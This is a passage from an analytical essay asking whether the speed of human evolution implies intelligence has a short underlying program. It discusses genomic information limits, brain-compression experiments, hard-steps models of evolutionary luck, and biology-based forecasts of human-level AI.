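Here r is the reward an animal has just received, V is how much future reward it expects in a given situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. δ measures how much better things went than expected. If it is positive, the animal should become more likely to repeat what it just did. AI researchers developed this rule in the 1980s. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that it matched recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which fired when juice arrived unexpectedly and stopped firing when expected juice didn't come. The formula doesn't explain how a brain recognises which situation it is in, which may be the harder part.

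The cerebellum may also have a short description. It contains most of the brain's neurons, but they belong to only a few main types and connect in much the same pattern throughout.

### The icing and the cake

Yudkowsky describes human intelligence as "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence". Applying this to AI research, he would be astonished if engineers who had taken 80 years to build a machine with the intelligence of *Homo erectus* then needed another 90 to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because anyone who could build the first machine would already know how to build a cortex, a cerebellum and the rest. Those parts took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, while the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took less than two million.

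He makes an exception for the case where the engineers matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks by methods quite unlike a brain's, as chess programs beat people without thinking as people do. Such methods might not extend to what only modern humans can do.

This argument gives some support to the word "suddenly" in step 5, since progress from ape level to human level might be quick. It doesn't support "soon" for anyone who has not yet built the ape part, because the small size of the last step doesn't show how long the earlier ones will take. Yudkowsky is optimistic about the ape part for a separate reason. Engineers have foresight, which natural selection lacks, so he expects each stage to be easier for them than it was for evolution, though evolution has a long head start.

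### What fits in a genome

The genome offers a way to limit the size of the whole cake. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can be one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to specify:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

*Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc. The brain's wiring would take up vastly more space. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand synapses each. To name the neuron at the far end of a synapse takes about 37 bits, so a full list needs:

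10¹⁴ × log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By contrast, the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table recording whether each one connects to each of the others would take about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

The figure of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits is the length of a list, which can be much larger than the algorithmic complexity of what it lists. For example, if every neuron connected only to its four nearest neighbours, one short rule would describe the wiring of a brain of any size. The genome can't contain the list, so the details of human wiring must come from rules of this general kind, chance during growth, or experience.

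Much of the genome probably isn't useful either. In 2014 Chris Rands, Gerton Lunter and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves about 8 per cent of it, or roughly 60 megabytes. Some of that is for parts of the body other than the brain, such as the liver and bones. By the earlier rough count, the useful genetic changes on the human line come to about 136 kilobytes, which is about 0.2 per cent of the length of the genetic program they modify.

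A 60-megabyte design is simple enough that a large organisation could write it if it knew what to write, but it is far too much for a small group with one good idea. For comparison, the source code of Linux, an operating system that thousands of programmers have worked on for decades, is about 140 megabytes compressed. The 60 megabytes is an estimate of what evolution used, so the shortest program that does the same job could be far shorter.

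### Zador's genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the *genomic bottleneck*. Evolved instructions for wiring a brain reach the next generation only through the genome, so they must be highly compressed.

Zador thinks animals do inherit a great deal. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Like Kokotajlo, Zador thinks selection favours instincts because learning takes time and an animal may die before it has learned. Animals often inherit a framework for learning. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on where they go.

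If Zador is right, the design that apes inherited contained a lot of built-in knowledge as well as a learning algorithm, which makes a very short program for an animal's mind less likely. But he also thinks the genome's limited capacity may be useful, because a genome with no room for special cases has to contain general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. In support, he points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so the human genome could have been bigger. This is weak evidence, because most of a lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences that do little, and harmful mutations limit how much useful information a species can maintain, however much DNA it has.

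### Compressing artificial brains

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador and Alexei Koulakov, tested whether a small "genome" could produce a network that works without training. In one experiment, they used an artificial neural network with 636,010 adjustable numbers, most of them connection strengths, to recognise handwritten digits. They gave each neuron a label of zeros and ones, representing the molecules on a real neuron's surface that help other neurons find it. A second, much smaller network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly they should connect.

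The team trained the two networks in turn. They trained the large one on digits for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the large one's connection strengths as closely as possible. The large network then started again from these approximate strengths, and the cycle repeated. Eventually, the small network could generate a large one that was good at the task before any training of its own.

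| Task | Compression | Score before practice | Score of a fully trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| The same, with a smaller genome | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on all of these. When the researchers shuffled the generated connection strengths in the digit network, its score fell to that level, so the score depended on how the strengths were arranged and not just on their typical size. For the video game BeamRider, a genome about 3,500 times smaller than the network still gave nearly the full score. A simulated running animal called HalfCheetah was harder to compress, and the main result used a genome only 4.9 times smaller. The uncompressed networks for this task often made the animal slide upside down or tumble instead of running,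 while the compressed ones made it run normally. The compressed networks also adapted sooner when the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger.

Other results gave less support to the idea that compression extracts general knowledge. A genome from the digit task made a network slightly slower at learning to recognise clothes. The photograph genome did help with reading house numbers, about as much as copying all the original connections did. Zador had suggested that inherited wiring lets animals learn rapidly, but in the photograph task itself, the compressed networks only started from a higher score than untrained ones and learned no faster.

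The method also differs from evolution in that it put what the large network learned back into the genome, whereas animals can't pass on what they learn through their DNA. The team says the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution, but this shortcut makes the genomes much easier to find. The compression ratios are far below 600,000. The smallest possible genome in this scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so much larger networks could in principle have much higher ratios, but nobody has shown this for a network that does anything like what a brain does.

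*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) extends the method by describing a version in which the genome stores a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value, which better matches the randomness of real development. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), compressed networks did as well as directly trained ones on two tasks that need memory. The uncompressed network for the easier task was harder to compress within each module than the one for the harder task, so an intricate circuit doesn't prove that the problem it solves needs an intricate solution.

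These experiments make it plausible that a short genome can specify useful skills. But each genome served one narrow task, so the results can't show how short a genome for general intelligence could be.

### What the cell adds

A genome can do nothing without a cell to read it, and an embryo's growth relies on chemistry that the genome doesn't have to describe. For instance, a gene lists the building blocks of a protein, but physics folds them into a working shape. *Complex computation from developmental priors* calls it a mystery how development unpacks a genome into circuits for particular tasks. A critic can object that the length of the genome leaves out most of what is needed, just as the length of a Python script leaves out the software that runs it.

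In the terms of section 2, the cell and its surroundings are the computer, and the objection is that the interpreter may be long. There are some reasons to doubt this. An egg passes on information besides its DNA sequence, including chemical marks that help control which genes are active. The most common kind can occur at about 28 million places in the human genome. At one bit each, these marks would add only 3.5 megabytes, and the embryo erases most of them. In 2001 a cow gave birth to a cloned gaur, a wild ox from Asia, after researchers had put a gaur's DNA into a cow's egg. Apparently the egg did not need separate instructions for making a gaur. Such experiments work only between close relatives, though, so they don't show how much information all eggs have in common.

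The laws of physics are also short enough to write down, so the interpreter may add little to the length of the program, but it would add enormously to the running time. No computer could simulate every molecule in a growing brain. An engineer would have to replace the chemistry with faster rules for wiring neurons, and nobody knows how long those rules would be. They could be much shorter than the genome, which has to specify every protein, or longer, if chemistry gives cells a lot of useful complexity that the genome doesn't have to specify. The genome's length is therefore a reasonable upper limit for *some* program for a brain, but a much less reliable one for a program fast enough to run, which is the kind step 4 requires.

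### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

The best evidence for a short set of wiring rules comes from the neocortex. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation, and that the visual and auditory areas differ mainly because one receives signals from the eyes and the other from the ears. Hawkins bases his theory of a single learning algorithm on this idea. Most of the neocortex looks alike under a microscope, with six layers of cells and similar connections between them. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual and auditory areas is quite similar, although each has peculiarities.

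Experiments show that one area of the cortex can take over another's work. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that they had redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the hearing pathway in newborn ferrets. The animals responded to flashes as lights rather than sounds, using a part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes mistakes in their reading.

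But the cortex varies somewhat from area to area. In primates, neurons in the main visual area are packed several times as densely as in some other areas, and the motor cortex has hardly any of the layer that receives most incoming signals elsewhere. The rewired ferrets saw less sharply with their hearing cortex than normal ferrets do with their visual cortex, so the areas were not fully interchangeable. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex by the genes they used, and found 133 types. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other cells, but most types of excitatory neuron, which activate other cells and send signals over long distances, occurred in only one of the areas.

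Some specialisation also seems to be inborn. Zador cites research in which monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces the first time they saw them. He adds that people who lose a particular face-processing area never fully recover the ability, though damage in adulthood can't show whether another area could have learned to process faces in infancy.

But this variety doesn't need a long description. If every pair of the 133 types had its own connection strength, and each strength took one byte, the table would take 133 × 133 bytes, or about 18 kilobytes. The real connection rules also depend on distance and layer, and a full description would include the learning rules, but even a hundred times as much would be less than 2 megabytes. Uniformity alone is weaker evidence than Hawkins's supporters may hope, since a repeated unit can be intricate. The cortex looks fairly simple because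 the number of cell types and the differences between areas are both modest compared with its 16 billion neurons.

The rest of the brain is more varied. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues divided the cells of the human brain into 461 broad groups and more than 3,000 narrower ones, and found much of the diversity in older regions such as the brainstem. A table with one byte for each pair of narrower groups would take up about 11 megabytes. Many of these cells help control breathing, hunger and sleep, and a thinking machine might not need them.

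### Hanson's accumulated details

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any compact theory explains why minds work. In a 2010 essay reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagines someone who discovers a deep theory of cities, uses it to build a perfect city and conquers the world with the profits. Nobody worries about this, he says, because cities succeed mostly by "getting lots of details right". He thinks minds are similar, with parts that depend on each other in so many ways that gradual improvement works better than a complete redesign.

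Hanson had earlier defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. He thought its approach might be right because knowing a great deal could matter more than a clever architecture. Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee's brain has much the same architecture as ours and is far more sophisticated than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Typing that sentence into a computer doesn't give it the knowledge either. Hanson answered that computers can already do many things chimpanzees can't, so researchers don't need to start by copying chimpanzees.

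Yudkowsky's example shows that facts are of little use without the right machinery, but not that the machinery is simple, because a chimpanzee's brain could itself be a huge collection of details. Hanson can also accept that the last genetic step was short. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, Hanson thinks the key difference between humans and chimpanzees is cumulative culture.

The genome limits how many of Hanson's details can be inherited, but sixty megabytes could hold about a million separate details of 500 bits each. If general intelligence depends on a large share of these, step 4 is false even though humans evolved quickly. A brain can also acquire details by learning. If general intelligence depends mainly on learned details, Hanson could be right about adult minds even if the program that learns them is short.

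## Could Earth be a lucky case?

Earth may well have been lucky, but probably not through a series of improbable changes since the human line began. Observers like us can only live where intelligence evolved, so its appearance here is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Better evidence comes from clever animals that are distantly related to humans, and from the dates of major events in life's history. A single very lucky change on the human line remains possible, and even a change that required no luck could have produced a complicated mind.

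### Why every observer sees a success

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level minds, and most planets with life produce such minds. In the other, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level minds. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

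Observers can only find themselves in places where observers evolved, which creates a bias called an observation selection effect. Similarly, everyone at a dinner for lottery winners has won, but the guests can't conclude that winning is easy. The effect also matters for any plan to re-run evolution on computers. If Earth was very lucky, engineers might have to simulate a vast number of planets to produce intelligence once.

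However, the argument from speed also depends on how fast intelligence evolved. Observers must find that intelligence evolved on their planet, but the last stage could have taken 6 million years or 600 million. The selection effect therefore doesn't refute the argument, and we need to look at the dates.

### What can you infer from existing?

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

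Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all the people God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

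The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you learn your room number, you should favour tails by 100 to 1. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, which leaves heads and tails at 50 per cent each.

If we treat ourselves as a random sample of evolved civilisations, our existence isn't evidence about whether intelligence is common or rare, because every such civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. But if our existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, it multiplies the odds that intelligence is common by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Other evidence that favoured rare intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion would not outweigh this.

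Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who gives some initial probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like us should become certain that it does. Even someone who accepts these consequences can conclude only that intelligence is not extremely rare, which doesn't show how long a program for it would be.

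Under self-sampling, we can still learn from traits that observers don't need. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of the planets with observers like us. Finding that bats use it favours the higher figure by 100 to 1, because we could have existed without echolocation on our planet.

### Clever animals on distant branches

The same reasoning applies to clever animals that are not our ancestors, such as the octopuses, crows and elephants that Salamon and colleagues cited as evidence that intelligence is intelligible. Our lineage split from that of octopuses at least 560 million years ago, that of crows about 300 million years ago and that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Yet all three groups evolved tool use. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, although nobody had trained her to.

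Shulman and Bostrom conclude from such cases only that evolving this much intelligence from early nervous systems did not take extraordinary luck.

Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 examined how independently the brain circuits of birds and mammals evolved. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues tracked when and where neurons formed in chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals process sights and sounds with similar circuits in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals. But the neurons in these circuits formed at different times and places in each species, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately.

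Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared the genes that cells in this region use. Chickens shared most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but many of their excitatory neurons had diverged. The gene activity of two areas of the chicken pallium that develop far apart also became more alike as they matured. Evolution and development can apparently reach similar circuits by different routes, which makes those circuits less likely to be a fluke. However, findings in chickens may not hold for crows, and the studies were more about circuits for the senses than about reasoning.

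In slides for a talk, Shulman gives three possible explanations for the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. It may instead require one very unlikely step beyond the level these animals reached. Or the worm-like ancestor they share with us may have had a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend, and all its clever descendants may owe their intelligence to that luck.

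An ancestor's contribution can be easy to miss. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Nervous systems may have been a similar piece of luck, since Shulman and Bostrom say they evolved only once. Some biologists now think comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied sea animals, evolved neurons separately, which would mean less luck was involved.

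Shulman and Bostrom add that an octopus's or a crow's intelligence, like a chess program's, may have limits that its behaviour doesn't reveal. If a crow's brain can't be extended to human level, its evolution shows only that crow-level intelligence is easy to reach.

No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence that Earth was lucky than it seems. Humans have caused many extinctions and already fill the role of a toolmaking species that dominates its environment. If the first such species usually prevents others from evolving, most civilisations will be alone on their planets, even where intelligence evolves easily.

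### Carter's argument and Hanson's locks

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found it suspicious that intelligence had taken about as long to appear as a planet like ours stays habitable. The time intelligence takes to evolve depends on biology, while the time a planet stays habitable depends on the physics of its star, so one might have been thousands of times longer than the other.

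Carter considered how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. If it took far less time than a planet stays habitable, we would probably have appeared much earlier. If it takes far longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them before the habitable period ends. Carter preferred the second possibility, so he concluded that intelligence is very rare.

He suggested that the difficulty lay in a small number of hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the period in which a planet can support life. The origin of life may have been one, and the origin of eukaryotes, organisms with complex cells like ours, may have been another.

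*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) extended the model and illustrated it with locks. Suppose someone has to pick five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The locks take an average of 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours to open. Many people try, each with one hour, and we hear only about those who open all five. In one successful attempt, the times from shortest to longest were 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. The times for the two easy locks are much shorter than the rest, but the other three are nearly equal, even though the hardest of those three locks is a hundred times harder than the easiest.

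A very hard lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour. Its difficulty affects how many people succeed, but has little effect on when the lock opens for those who do. In a successful attempt, the hard locks therefore open at random times spread over the hour. On average, the gaps between these times are equal to each other and to the time left at the end.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the formula for a planet. If there are n hard steps and the planet is habitable for a period T, the average time of step m is:

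mT / (n + 1)

Five steps in 5.5 billion years would come about 0.9 billion years apart, with about the same time remaining after the last one. This fits fairly well with how much longer Earth is expected to stay habitable. Carter at first assumed that the habitable period would last 10 billion years, which allowed only one or two steps. After others shortened that estimate, he raised the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

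A much larger number of steps would be hard to reconcile with the time we have left. If 80 per cent of the habitable period has passed, a planet that eventually completes all n steps has a 0.8ⁿ chance of having finished them by now. That chance is 21 per cent for seven steps but about one in five billion for a hundred.

### How much luck fits into six million years?

Suppose there were five hard steps, and the last was completed just now, after 4 billion years of evolution. The other four could have happened at any time in those 4 billion years, with equal probability. The 6 million years since the human line split from the chimpanzee line are 0.15 per cent of that period, so the chance that at least one of the four happened in them is:

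1 − (1 − 6/4,000)⁴ ≈ 0.006

That is 0.6 per cent, and with ten hard steps it would still be only 1.3 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that there was very probably at most one hard step in this period. So the change from ape to human was probably not a run of extreme luck.

One hard step is still possible, because observers appear soon after the last hard step, whenever it happens. Watson thinks the combination of traits that separates us from other animals was a hard step. He sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

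The speed of human evolution may be only weak evidence against luck. The wait for a lucky change begins when the change first becomes possible, which may be long before the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Suppose only one hard step was left, and Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. If the step became possible with the first primates, 60 million years ago, the chance that it would happen by now, given that it happens while Earth is habitable, is 60/1,060, or about 6 per cent. If it became possible 500 million years ago, the chance is a third. Our early arrival is therefore evidence against a hard final step, but we can't tell how strong it is without knowing when some animal first had everything else the step required.

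Some kinds of luck can't be detected from the dates of evolutionary events. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that several kinds of nervous system can evolve quickly, but only one can be extended to human-level intelligence. Whichever appears first takes over and excludes the others. On most planets the wrong kind appears first, and human-level intelligence never evolves. On the few planets where the right kind appears first, the events leading to intelligence happen at ordinary times.

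The 0.6 per cent figure also depends on completed steps being permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, modelled disasters that can undo a step, and found that hard steps could then come quickly or in clusters. If disasters often destroy progress, the planets that succeed will tend to be those that finished the remaining steps before the next disaster. Shulman and Bostrom think realistic disaster rates would have only a modest effect.

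Even if the last 6 million years of evolution required no luck, human intelligence could still be complicated, because evolution can reliably build a complicated design in useful stages. An unlikely step could also be a simple one, since even short programs can be hard to find.

### How slow were the major steps?

Most work on Carter's model assumes that the steps were hard and estimates how many there were. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead lists transitions and estimates how long each would take on average. Its longest list contains the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

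They began with almost no opinion about these averages, treating every order of magnitude from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years as equally likely. They then used the dates of the transitions to revise these probabilities, and corrected for the selection effect by considering only histories in which all four transitions happened in time. The table shows how the dates changed the probability that intelligence had a reasonable chance of evolving on a planet like Earth.

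| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence in time | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

The probabilities fall because the dates rule out very short average waits but not very long ones. If eukaryotes usually evolved within a million years, they should have appeared much sooner than they did. An average wait of a trillion years fits the dates about as well as one of a trillion trillion, because either way, a planet with observers must be one where the transition happened within the habitable period.

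The result therefore depends heavily on the longest wait one is willing to consider. With three transitions, the team would have had to rule out average waits above 40 billion years to reach even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one in ten chance of evolving. They consider that limit unreasonable because a transition might need a rare combination of many parts. For the transition to human intelligence, they base this partly on Berwick and Chomsky's theory that Merge made language possible. If language instead evolved in a dozen useful steps, which de Boer's calculations allow, extremely long waits are much less plausible for that transition.

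Even if the team is right about the whole history of life, their result doesn't show that the change from ape to human was unlikely. The last transition in their longest list runs from early sexual reproduction, 1.2 billion years ago, to humans. Most of the difficulty in that transition could lie in the evolution of animals or of brains.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the self-indication assumption would reverse their conclusion. They reject it partly because it would undermine any other scientific result implying that the universe has fewer observers. Evidence that a transition happened twice would be a less controversial reason to change the result. For example, multicellular life is thought to have evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically unlikely.

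The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver criticised the work in *A Lonely Universe*, a review in Inference. According to a letter replying to him in Inference, he seems to accept that humans were unlikely to evolve on Earth, but doubts that life elsewhere has to go through the same transitions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already argued that if there were much easier routes to intelligence, most observers would have evolved by one of them, and we should expect to find such a route in our own past. This answer assumes that we are typical observers, but it does make a large number of easy alternatives less likely.

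### Was Earth slow to become habitable?

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. They look at five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, animals, and humans. The main reason for thinking these were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

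They argue that some of these events may have happened more than once, with later extinctions hiding the evidence. For instance, plants and algae photosynthesise using structures descended from bacteria that an ancestor took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from other bacteria only about 100 million years ago. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If it had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would probably not know that the event had happened twice.

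Other events may have happened only once because the first success prevented a second. Once one group of organisms uses a resource efficiently, newcomers that use it less well are unlikely to survive. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have done the same to Neanderthals and other relatives with similar abilities, although researchers disagree about whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

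Mills and colleagues attribute the long delays to changes in the environment. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals also needed oxygen, though much less of it. On this account, each step happened reasonably soon after conditions allowed it. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have refuted it.

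Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea by assuming that the last transitions were impossible until there was enough oxygen. This removed much of the evidence for long waits and made short ones more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still went to waits so long that intelligence had less than a one in 10¹² chance of evolving.

Watson treats the proposal of Mills and colleagues as a defensible alternative, but he prefers to keep the hard steps and add delays. The atmosphere filled with oxygen hundreds of millions of years after the photosynthesis that produces it had evolved, and eukaryotes took more than a billion years to help make the planet suitable for large animals. If no further hard step can happen during delays that add up to D, the average time of the last one is:

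(nT + D) / (n + 1)

Watson takes T as 5.7 billion years and D as 1.5 billion. With two steps, humans would arrive after 4.3 billion years on average, and with three, after 4.65 billion. Both are close to the actual figure of about 4.5 billion. Without the delays, four steps fit best. His preferred candidates for the steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, and the distinctive traits of humans.

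Oxygen can't explain why a species capable of technology appeared only now, since there has been enough of it for 400 million years. Mills and colleagues mention that an industrial civilisation in the distant past might have left no evidence we would recognise, but nobody has found any sign of one. They place more weight on how many animals share the ingredients of human intelligence, such as tool use and learning from others. These shared abilities make it less likely that human intelligence required a large final leap, but they don't explain why only our lineage developed them to this extent.

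Astronomers may be able to test part of this disagreement by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If there were no hard steps, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have plenty of oxygen, whereas Watson predicts that we will almost certainly not find one where photosynthesis has produced it. Such observations could show whether oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a lucky accident on Earth. We would learn much less from them about the change from ape to human, because a planet can have an oxygen-rich atmosphere for hundreds of millions of years before human-like intelligence evolves.

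## What has been concluded about AI, and how has it fared?

People have used human evolution to argue that engineers can build human-level AI, that it may arrive suddenly, and that intelligence has a simple core researchers have yet to find. The claim that engineers can build human-level AI has held up best, but it never depended on how fast humans evolved. AI has so far improved in many steps and been useful along the way, which counts against a sudden arrival. Nobody knows, though, what will happen once AI does most of the work of improving AI. The search for a simple core is still open, but current AI shows that a short program can learn a great deal when given an enormous amount of human writing.

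### Can engineers do what evolution did?

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that people should be able to create intelligence, because natural selection had produced several examples of it under severe constraints. Shulman and Bostrom quote his comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea into a short argument: evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and if evolution can do that, we can probably build human-level AI before long.

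This argument would work just as well if humans had taken a billion years to evolve from apes, and it allows intelligence to be as complicated as a brain. It assumes that Earth was not extraordinarily lucky and that engineers are at least as capable as natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers has to be based on something other than evolution. Someone who is sure enough that engineers will keep finding clever methods doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

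Engineers could also copy the process itself by running evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's life. A model that lumps neurons together might need only one, and a highly detailed model around 10¹⁰. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies the cost by a billion:

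10²⁵ neurons × (1 to 10¹⁰) operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but the figures they list don't seem to allow anything below 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would bring the supercomputer's speed to only about 10³¹.

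Engineers could avoid much of this work. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immunity to parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it often selects against intelligence because large brains have disadvantages. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. They doubt that engineers would need to copy nature faithfully, since an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably produce it more efficiently.

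AI companies instead train a neural network by calculating, for each of its billions of adjustable numbers, which direction of change would reduce its errors, and then adjusting all the numbers at once. Natural selection has no such information about individual connections in a brain and acts only on the overall result, which is how many offspring the animal leaves. The estimate for re-running evolution therefore shows how much computation one possible method would need, but it is little guide to the method that engineers used.

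### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used these ideas to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation needed in several ways, three of which used biological totals.

| Estimate | Assumption | Operations, roughly | Weight |
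| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs while growing up | 10²⁴ before adjustments | 5% |
| Genome | The AI has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave most of the remaining weight to estimates based on the size of the human brain and on how neural networks learn. Combining all the estimates, she put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

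Her evolution estimate is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom give operations per second. A computer that performs 10³⁴ operations per second would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ in a year, so the two estimates nearly agree if one uses the neuron model that needs the least computation.

Of the three estimates, the genome estimate comes closest to treating intelligence as algorithmically simple, because it assumes that a design of about 750 megabytes is enough. Finding that design would still take a huge amount of computation, because testing a change to a genome means simulating enough of the resulting animal's life to see how well it does.

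The research group Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest training runs of 2025, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is hundreds of times the unadjusted lifetime figure, but the evolution figure is about 200 trillion times larger. Models trained with this much computation could write working software and hold a conversation on most subjects, so the evolution figure looks like a very loose upper limit on the computation such abilities require. But these models learned from text written by billions of people, so the training figure leaves out much of the work behind their abilities.

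### Did evolution run into diminishing returns?

Yudkowsky compares the progress of an AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first artificial one, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If that average had been below 1, the reaction would have died out. Similarly, each improvement to an AI might help it make a larger one, or improvements might become so much harder that the process stalls.

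Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence of whether each gain in intelligence is much harder than the last. If it were, later stages should have taken much longer. By his dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. He admits that these species are arbitrary markers, but adds that brain size, tools, campfires and throat anatomy all seem to show steady or accelerating change.

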